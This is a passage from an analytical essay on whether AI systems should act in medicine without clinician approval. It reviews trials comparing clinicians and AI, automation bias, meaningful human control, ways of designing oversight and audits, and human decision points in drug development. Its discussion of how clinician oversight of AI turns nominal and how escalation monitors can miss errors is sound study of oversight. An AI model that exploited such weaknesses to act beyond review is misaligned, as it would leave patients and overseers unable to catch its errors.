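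The NOHARM benchmark measures danger more directly. Its developers tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and scores on tests of medical knowledge predicted safety only moderately well. A hospital that chose its software by diagnostic accuracy could therefore get a more dangerous system than it expected.

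The arithmetic supports a narrower kind of review than most human-in-the-loop policies require. If a hospital lets the system act on routine blood tests but sends every proposed amputation to a surgeon, the surgeon has fewer chances to overrule the system when it is right, and may save a limb each time he catches an error. He could still do harm by delaying an operation the patient urgently needed. But removing him would require evidence about amputations, not just good results on ordinary diagnoses.

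### What happened to real patients

Few of the comparisons involve patients receiving care. Emanuel and his co-authors cite one that does, a 2023 randomized trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard physician care. The AI improved treatment, but the task, like the insulin pump's, has a fixed goal and allows quick correction.

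*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, health workers with a three-year diploma, to use the clinics' record software with or without help from GPT-4o. The model read what the officer typed and flagged possible mistakes in green, yellow or red.

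An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda Health, which runs the clinics. In the later trial, independent experts were also more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans that officers recorded with the model's help.

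Patients did not clearly get better more often with AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They estimated the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

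The comparisons with the clearest results for AI alone are also the furthest from patients:

| Study | Cases | Measure | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 6 written cases | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 5 written cases | Treatment and management | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 76 emergency records, on arrival | Correct or very close diagnosis | 55% and 50% | Not tested | 67% |
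| Liévin and colleagues | 100 scenarios with actors | Appropriate plan at first visit | 72% | Not tested | 95% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,347 patients analysed | Treatment failure (lower is better) | 2.0% | 2.2% | Not tested |

The physician Sumant Ranji uses the Kenyan trial to answer the JAMA essay. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he uses a standard distinction from research on healthcare quality between processes, such as making a diagnosis or following a guideline, and outcomes, such as recovery or death. Hospitals have spent decades improving easily measured processes, but patients have not always done better. Most of the essay's evidence concerns processes, so in his view it does not yet show that AI gives better care. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly concluded that the essay's claim "remains unproven".

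Ranji is right about the gap in the evidence, but the Kenya trial supports his case less than it first seems to, because no patients received care from AI alone. The trial tested clinicians using AI, and its disappointing results are what Emanuel and his co-authors expect from such teams.

The officers' responses to the model's warnings even give the essay some support. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the model issued when it flagged an officer's entry as wrong or harmful. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was not justified in 716 cases.

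This looks like the override problem in an ordinary clinic, but the officer may have had good reasons that were not recorded. The officer had met the patient and may have known, for example, that she could not afford the better drug or would not come back for a test. The model had only what the officer had typed, and the expert panel may not have had much more. Even so, such reasons probably don't explain most of the 716.

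The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because few treatments failed in either group. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. Requiring proof of fewer deaths before allowing any autonomous system in primary care could therefore delay approval for a very long time.

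Ranji's standard applies to physicians as well. If better processes do not guarantee better outcomes, a rule that a physician must approve every decision also needs evidence that it improves outcomes, and its supporters rarely offer any. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. It is still reasonable to ask for more evidence from people who want to change an existing practice, particularly where a mistake could spread to hundreds of hospitals before anyone noticed.

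Researchers could answer Ranji with a trial that randomly assigns similar patients to clinicians, clinicians with AI, or AI alone, and then follows their health. Emanuel says that gaps in regulation, liability and payment prevent such studies. Even if he is right, his forecast for 2030 depends on research that hospitals have hardly begun. In the meantime, Ranji's reply is a good reason not to hand over diagnosis or treatment in general to AI. His reply is weaker for a task such as adjusting insulin, where the process being measured is closely tied to the patient's health.

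### Choices with no correct answer

The override arithmetic assumes that each case has a right answer. This is usually a fair assumption for a diagnosis, since a patient either has a clot in her lung or does not. It is much less clear that there is a right answer about whether the woman with the infected foot should have an amputation. One patient in her position might accept it for the better chance of survival, another might refuse, and both could be right.

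Studies of treatment avoid this difficulty by letting experts decide what counts as correct. The essay's fourth task is prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, which it reports AMIE did appropriately in 90% of simulated cases, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Guidelines already contain a judgement about which risks are worth taking, so a physician may lose marks for leaving out a recommended drug because the patient hates its side effects. This cannot explain the whole gap, particularly since the patients were actors, but it makes the gap hard to interpret.

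Chess is a poor model of medical care for the same reason. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but a treatment can succeed by one patient's standard and fail by another's. Software that always chose the treatment most likely to prolong life would be optimizing for a goal that some patients don't share.

The American Medical Association's framework of August 2026, which Southwick quotes, gives physicians the task of making decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". But even if a choice depends on the patient's values, it does not follow that a physician should make it. Clinicians often underestimate their patients' pain, and in about a third of cases even relatives are wrong about what a patient would want. An AI system might even have more time than the woman's surgeon to ask her what she wants.

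The objection therefore limits the essay's argument but does not restore the physician's authority. The five tasks mostly concern the first two of Pellegrino's three questions, what is wrong with the patient and what can be done. On those questions, the evidence is already strong enough to justify proper trials of AI acting alone. None of the studies tests who should answer the third question, what should be done, because their marking schemes fix the answer in advance.

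A patient's refusal also differs from a physician's override. If the system recommends amputation and the woman refuses, a researcher who scored the decision against expert opinion could count her refusal as an error that lowered the system's accuracy. Hospitals scored this way could improve their results by ignoring what patients want. Emanuel and his co-authors argue for removing the physician's power to change the software's answer, but their evidence gives no reason to remove the patient's power to refuse it.

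## When a human decision is more than a signature

A patient's power to refuse treatment means little if nobody tells her what the software has chosen. A clinician's power to overrule the software can mean just as little if the hospital gives him so many recommendations to approve that he reads none of them properly.

Suppose a third hospital requires a surgeon to approve every operation its AI system proposes. On Monday he examines the woman's infected foot, talks to her about the stairs to her flat and approves the amputation. On Friday he is running late, and he approves another patient's amputation on his phone after reading only her name and the word "gangrene". He had the right to decide in both cases, but he only really decided on Monday. If the system had mixed up two patients' scans, he would probably have noticed on Monday, but on Friday he would have approved amputating a healthy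 leg.

If every surgeon there worked as he did on Friday, the software would in practice decide which patients lost a leg, even though the hospital's rules described the software as an aid to surgeons.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop approves each output, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives examples from clinical trials. A researcher in the loop confirms each volunteer the software selects. A researcher on the loop lets software process reports of minor side effects and handles only the ones it flags as difficult. The paper recommends approval in advance for riskier uses and monitoring for low-risk ones.

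These terms describe a person's place in the process, not what she can do there. Davy van de Sande and two co-authors set four conditions for real oversight, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. The clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. She also needs information from somewhere other than the system, and her authority means little if using it damages her career. For the surgeon, real oversight would require the following:

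- He has evidence that did not come from the system. If he reads only its summary of the scan, he can't tell that the summary describes another patient.
- He has time to consider that evidence before the operation.
- He knows enough surgery to judge the foot, and enough about the system to know where it tends to fail.
- He can refuse without losing pay, missing a target or writing a report that nobody would want if he agreed.
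- His refusal stops the operation, and comes early enough to matter.

A cardiologist who follows a defibrillator's data from her office may meet all of these conditions except the last.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it became popular before anyone had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing, both adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

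Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so its behaviour would change if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It was right when the wolves were in snow and the huskies were not, but it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a clinical system could recommend amputation for the right patients by recognising the scanner a hospital used for its sickest patients, then fail when the hospital replaced that scanner.

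Tracing means that the system's actions are "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it, as quoted from the paper in *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of physicians' attitudes to decision support. That person does not have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who have a duty to check before take-off that the cockpit systems will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot could not have discovered a fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers or inspectors.

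Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. An insulin pump can meet both while the patient sleeps. It responds to the glucose level she cares about, and she and her clinician understand what they have set it to do. A system can fail both conditions even if a person approves everything it does.

A clinician who has to approve 100 AI orders in an hour has 36 seconds for each. One order might restart a blood thinner for a man who told a nurse yesterday that he had vomited blood, which the nurse recorded in a free-text note that the system doesn't read. Tracking fails for this order unless the clinician finds the note in 36 seconds without knowing that it exists. If the other 99 orders are for routine blood tests and the system reads everything relevant to them, tracking may succeed for those orders, but then her approval adds very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful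 human control* makes the general point that adding a person does not guarantee effective control over a system that works much faster and at a much larger scale than she can.

Her name on every order does not satisfy tracing either. If she freely accepted the workload, knowing that the system ignored free-text notes, some responsibility traces to that choice. If her manager set the pace and threatened to replace her for slowing down, more of it traces to the manager. If nobody at the hospital or the developer understood that the system ignored the notes, tracing fails, although some of them may be at fault for not finding out.

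Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. Their account also leaves open whose reasons should count, and the woman, her surgeon and her insurer may want different things. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who put the clinician's judgement first, also call for traceable and explainable outputs, openness with patients, authority for clinicians over the final result, and a ban on forced automation. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed the concept of meaningful human control in healthcare and found no consistent account of which conditions are essential.

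### What happens to people who check machines

Forty-four physicians took part in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the model's ordinary recommendations, while the other got recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

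Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the other group was misled on three cases and also lost useful help on them. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the trial included no untrained physicians. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the problem, but not that training is useless.

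Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Real systems make far fewer errors, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so accuracy may drop less in practice.

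A missing warning can be as harmful as a wrong one. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% without its help and 39% with it. People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

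*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, found almost nothing in physicians' notes to distinguish those who had used the chatbot from those who hadn't. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would have done with seriously wrong advice.

Someone who checks a machine also needs to be able to do the task without it. In a study reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

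The doctors' skills may have declined, but the study wasn't randomized. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. AI improves detection while it is in use. In one randomized trial, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients could therefore be better off overall even if their doctors became worse at noticing when the AI had failed.

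People who approve a machine's choices may also stop feeling responsible for them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software left all six actions available or blocked all but four, two or one. It always left the right action available, except in the final emergency, when every action caused a crash.

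Participants with only one available action made better decisions but felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all could not save the drone.

A clinician whose screen offers only an "approve" button is much like the group with one action. A second button might restore her sense of responsibility, but if it leads to a hopeless treatment, she has no more control than before. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. A hospital could use them to create a moral crumple zone in which the clinician herself believes she deserves the blame. The study's participants were not clinicians, however, and it measured only how responsible they felt.

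### The BMJ's case against the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (2026), a BMJ essay by David Toro-Tobon and colleagues, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the flag is easier for her even if she is right about the cyst.

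The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this makes clinicians the final guarantors of systems they can't see inside, when caring for patients already takes all their time and attention. Responsibility for safety then shifts from developers to doctors. In the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly call the resulting oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

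The experiments on automation bias support the claim that clinicians are an unreliable failsafe, but they don't show that clinicians catch no errors. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who received flawed advice still scored 73%. An unreliable check can be worth having if developers and regulators don't treat it as a substitute for testing the system.

If too much responsibility has moved to the bedside, some of it has to move back. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the work among central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that introduces the system, and the clinician in the room. Van de Sande and his co-authors would build the conditions for oversight into every stage from buying a system to retiring it. Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, goes further. He argues in his work on government algorithms that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect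 of them, and he proposes relying mainly on institutions instead.

For the thyroid tool, this could mean that the hospital tested it on old scans before buying it and told clinicians how often it flagged harmless cysts. The endocrinologist would then have a figure to support her override. Sokol, in an opinion article that Sánchez cites, also proposes that clinicians record their reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation. That would make accepting one almost as much work as overriding it.

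### When the clinician and the AI disagree

A clinician who checks carefully will sometimes disagree with the system. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinner, but the experienced Dr Parker would give none and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines don't settle the question, because such a small clot may not need treatment and the drug could cause a serious bleed.

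Dr Parker could save time by deferring to the software, but Pozzi and colleagues think claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated. Deferring would also ignore what she had learned at the bedside, including the patient's fear of blood thinners after bad experiences with them.

She could overrule it instead, which keeps the decision with someone who can be held responsible for it. But the guidelines that give clinicians this power rarely explain when to use it, and she might dismiss a correct warning. Pozzi and colleagues mention the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerized safety system. Whether overruling helps on average depends on how many errors clinicians correct and how many they introduce.

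Dr Parker could also ask a colleague. Kempt and Nagel would require a second opinion whenever a physician's diagnosis and the AI's differ. A colleague can discuss reasons with her, which the software cannot do in the same way. But the delay may harm a patient with a clot, and the colleague may prefer a third treatment.

Kempt and Nagel's rule also leaves a decision unchecked when the physician and the software agree, even though both may be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such shared errors false confirmation and, according to Omeljančiuk and colleagues, estimate that they affect between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

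Pozzi and colleagues advise finding out what the disagreement is about. Dr Parker may have evidence that the software lacks. She may have the same evidence but give more weight to the earlier bleeding. Or the two recommendations may guard against different risks, the software's against the clot and hers against a bleed. Depending on the cause, she could repeat a test, look for more evidence or try a short course of blood thinner. Pozzi and colleagues oppose a standard protocol for every disagreement because the causes vary too much.

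This is good advice for a clinician with time to think, but it is less helpful at three in the morning when Dr Parker has four other patients. Hospitals probably need a default for urgent cases. A compromise isn't always safer, since a short course still carries some risk of bleeding and may not fully treat the clot.

If the disagreement is about which risk to take, a patient who is able to choose should settle it, not a second clinician.

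### Ways to arrange the check

Hospitals can also design the check to depend less on one clinician's alertness. If the clinician with 100 orders needs six minutes to review each one properly, she can review ten in an hour.

She could record her own decision before the system shows its answer. Her view would then be independent, but 100 orders would take ten hours, so the hospital would save no labour. Sánchez considers this habit part of sensible reliance on AI, but has no trial to support it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, though participants disliked them and were not clinicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested nearly the opposite arrangement, in which suggestions arrived while physicians were still gathering information,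 and reported a signal of overreliance.

In the review by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, however, clinicians benefited more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging the case first. Judging first also doesn't prevent false confirmation, and may make it more persuasive, because the AI's output then seems to support a view the clinician already holds.

A mandatory second opinion on every order would roughly double the staff time and delay urgent treatment. The second clinician should not see the first answer, since wrong advice from a human expert can mislead physicians as much as wrong advice from AI. Breast screening offers the best evidence on whether a second person is worth the extra time. The Swedish MASAI trial, with 105,934 women, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI scored each mammogram. Two radiologists read only the highest-risk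 mammograms, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

The AI-supported system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 under the usual system, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common than under the usual system. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so sorting the mammograms may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that hospitals can do better by giving some cases more human attention than others.

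This is the idea behind automatic escalation. The system would send the clinician the ten orders most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm, and she would have six minutes for each. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning signal that could support such a system. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning helped.

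Escalation fails when no model detects the error. If all four models misread an unusual pattern of blood flow, the system clears the wrong order, and clinicians may examine it less carefully than they would have without AI. A hospital can reduce this danger by sending every proposed amputation to a surgeon, however confident the system is.

The other 90 orders would take effect without review, but physicians could audit a random sample later, as they would in the final phase of Doctronic's pilot. If 2% of orders are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one error. But if physicians review only 10% of orders, each wrong order has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. Sampling takes little of physicians' time and protects future patients better than present ones, so it is more suitable for prescription renewals than for amputations.

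Evaluating many cases together can reveal faults that clinicians miss at the bedside. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis warning system from the software company Epic before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the system missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

Sánchez also proposes auditing how often clinicians override a system and how well they work without it, though he says researchers still need to test these measures. A low override rate may mean that the system is nearly always right, or that clinicians aren't reading its orders. Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screeners, and some test them by inserting images of weapons into the scans. A hospital could similarly plant wrong orders in a clinician's queue, as long as it cancelled any approved orders among them before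 they reached a patient.

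## Who decides in drug development

A hospital's AI system usually chooses among treatments that researchers have already tested on people. When a person first took each of those drugs, nobody knew exactly what it would do. Before that first dose, and at several points after it, someone has to decide whether to continue development. People in the industry call these points gates.

Rentosertib is a useful case because AI had an unusually large part in creating it. It is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to pick the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

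### Where an error reaches a body

| Gate | Who decides | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and a molecule | The company | Waste money and years of work |
| Allowing tests in people | A drug regulator and an ethics committee, either of which can refuse | Expose volunteers to a dangerous drug or dose |
| Joining the trial | The participant | Commit her to a risk she would have refused if she had understood it |
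| Giving a dose | The investigator, a clinician who runs the trial at one site | Injure that participant |
| Raising the dose | The company and investigators, often through a committee | Injure the next participants |
| Continuing a large trial | The company, usually on the advice of an independent safety board | Prolong harm, or end the test of a good drug |
| Allowing sales | The regulator | Harm many patients, or deny them a useful drug |

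Giving the first dose is a final decision, because a mistake cannot injure a participant before then. After a molecule is chosen, a regulator, an ethics committee, an investigator and a volunteer must all agree before anyone takes it, so that choice is not final.

A badly chosen molecule can still hurt people later, because a toxic drug may pass every animal test. A company can also drop a target that would have led to a good drug, without the patients who needed that drug ever finding out.

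### What people chose for rentosertib

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the drug. The company's software ranked possible targets by combining data from patients' lung tissue with scientific publications and maps of how proteins interact. The team limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that regulate other proteins, and set filters for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could act on the target. With those settings, the kinase TNIK ranked first. Other settings would probably have produced a different list, so TNIK's rank partly reflects what the team was looking for.

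The team also chose the pocket in TNIK where the drug should bind and specified some of the chemical contacts it should make there. Other software then generated molecules to fit. The early compounds blocked TNIK well, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down quickly. Laboratory tests revealed these faults before anyone took the drug, and further rounds of design led to rentosertib.

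Ren and colleagues report that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to nominating a drug candidate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives a reported cost of about $150,000 for this stage, but warns that both figures come from the industry itself. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers then tested rentosertib's safety and how the body processes it.

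The next trial, phase 2a, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 18, which took a placebo, 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that patients could continue their usual medicines. The main aim was to test safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. Rare problems included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

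Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the first figure and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the second. The difference between the groups is about 119 mL, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives it a range of −10 to 250 mL. The result is promising, but it does not rule out that the drug had no effect on lung function. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant gain over placebo, but that number compares patients with their own earlier measurements. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

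Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, which will compare the drug with placebo for 52 weeks. The company expects to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, and the main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines. No regulator has approved rentosertib. Zuojun Xu, the physician who leads the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

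AI has some influence on these later stages, since Insilico says it uses another program to predict the results of its trials. But people still decide whether a drug can move forward. To test an inhaled form of the drug, the company needed clearance from China's drug regulator, which it received in April 2026 for a phase 1 study of about 80 people (Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026)).

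A long trial such as phase 3 also needs someone to watch the results as they come in. Neither the patients nor their physicians know who is taking the drug, so companies usually appoint an independent board that can see the results for each group. Suppose that halfway through a trial with two equal groups, five patients on the drug have died and two on placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, at least five of the seven deaths would still fall in the drug group about 23% of the time. Software can calculate that figure immediately, but the board has to decide whether to expose the remaining patients to a possible added risk so that future patients get a clear answer.

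### An algorithm that recommends doses

Algorithms have advised on dosing in phase 1 cancer trials for decades. These trials usually look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Too much of the drug can poison them, while a dose that is too low may give a dying patient side effects and no benefit.

Most dose-finding trials use a rule called 3+3. Three patients take a low dose, and if none has a severe reaction, the next three take a higher dose. If one has a severe reaction, three more patients take the same dose. Once two patients at the same dose have had severe reactions, the researchers stop the trial and select the next lower dose. The rule ignores what happened at other doses, and nobody has to state how much risk is acceptable.

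In 1990, John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed an alternative, the continual reassessment method. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) explains how it works. Before the trial, clinicians choose a target risk of severe reactions, often between 20% and 35%, and estimate the risk at each dose. A statistical model turns these estimates into a curve that rises with the dose. After each patient or small group, the model uses the results to revise the whole curve, then recommends the dose with an estimated risk closest to the target.

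In a simplified example, the drug has only two possible curves, one mild and one harsh. The clinicians have set a target of 25% and think the two curves are equally likely. One patient takes the medium dose.

| Dose | Risk if mild | Risk if harsh | Estimate before | After a severe reaction | After no severe reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 17% | 11% |
| Medium | 10% | 40% | 25% | 34% | 22% |
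| High | 20% | 60% | 40% | 52% | 36% |

A severe reaction at this dose is four times as likely if the drug is harsh. If the patient has one, the probability that the drug is harsh rises from 50% to 80%:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

The estimated risk at the medium dose becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. The low dose, at 17%, is now slightly closer to the target, so the algorithm recommends it for the next patient. If the first patient has no severe reaction, the next one also takes the medium dose. Either way, the estimates for the low and high doses change even though nobody has taken those doses. Real trials use a continuous range of curves, but the reasoning is the same.

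This ability to learn about untested doses makes the method efficient, but it can also lead it to raise doses dangerously fast. Lévy, Zohar and colleagues (2006), in *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine*, used it in 18 patients with advanced leukaemia, with a target risk of 33% for a severe reaction. They first estimated a 50% risk at the highest dose, 6 mg per square metre of body surface a day. After three patients had taken 0.5 mg without a severe reaction, the model's estimate for the highest dose fell to 11%, and it recommended going straight to 6 mg.

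The investigators refused to give 6 mg "for ethical reasons" and gave the next three patients 3 mg instead. One had a severe reaction, with dangerously high blood sugar and a coma. By the end of the trial, the model estimated the risk at 6 mg to be 53%. Nobody had taken that dose to confirm the estimate, but it suggests that the investigators were right to refuse.

Researchers may overrule the method because it uses only part of what they know. Wheeler and colleagues describe a committee of researchers and clinicians that receives each recommendation and can choose another dose, for example because patients have had milder side effects that the model leaves out. They also recommend a rule against skipping untested doses, which builds some of the investigators' caution into the design.

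Human discretion can make a trial less cautious. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, a safety committee decided that one patient's reaction, first classified as severe, was not severe enough to count because it had resolved the same day. The model's risk estimates fell, and the committee gave the next patient a higher dose than anyone had yet received. Three of the 37 patients eventually had severe reactions. The committee may well have been right, but it had changed the data that the model used.

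According to Wheeler and colleagues, many comparisons have found that the method is more likely than 3+3 to identify the right dose and treats more patients close to that dose. But only 5.4% of 1,712 phase 1 trials published between 2008 and 2014 used any design based on a statistical model. One obstacle was a mistaken fear that clinicians could not overrule the recommendations. A better reason for reluctance, given in *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*, is that wrong starting assumptions can expose patients to toxic doses.

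The method is a good precedent for algorithmic advice but a poor one for AI with final authority, because people choose the acceptable risk, supply the starting estimates and can reject the result. But because it was adopted slowly, some patients in 3+3 trials received doses too low to help them when a better design was available.

### What the experts missed in 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody meant to calm the immune system by stimulating certain white blood cells. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received it in the first human trial. The first infusion began at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Symptoms began within one to two hours, and by midnight all six men needed intensive care. Their immune systems had released large amounts of signalling proteins, a reaction called a cytokine storm. All six survived, some with lasting injuries.

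The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs how the British regulator and an ethics committee reviewed the trial and let it go ahead. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the interval between infusions or the plans for treating a cytokine storm, and called the balance of benefit and risk "favourable". The ethics committee asked sensible questions about the volunteers' payment, screening for tuberculosis and an information sheet that was too technical. It also asked for an immunologist's opinion. A reply on the developer's own notepaper described the risk of a cytokine storm as low but not excluded. The committee did not question the plan to dose eight people within two hours.

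The reviews by the regulator and the ethics committees were less independent than they appeared. The body that oversaw the committees had advised them that they could generally rely on the regulator to assess safety, so they could easily miss a mistake the regulator had made.

Some of the danger was hard to foresee. The developer had tested the antibody on monkeys and seen no sign of serious harm. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* attributes this to certain white blood cells, which lose the molecule that the antibody attaches to as they mature in monkeys but keep it in humans. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew about this difference in 2006. An expert group led by Gordon Duff provisionally concluded that the animal studies had met the formal requirements but failed to predict a safe human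 dose (PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*).

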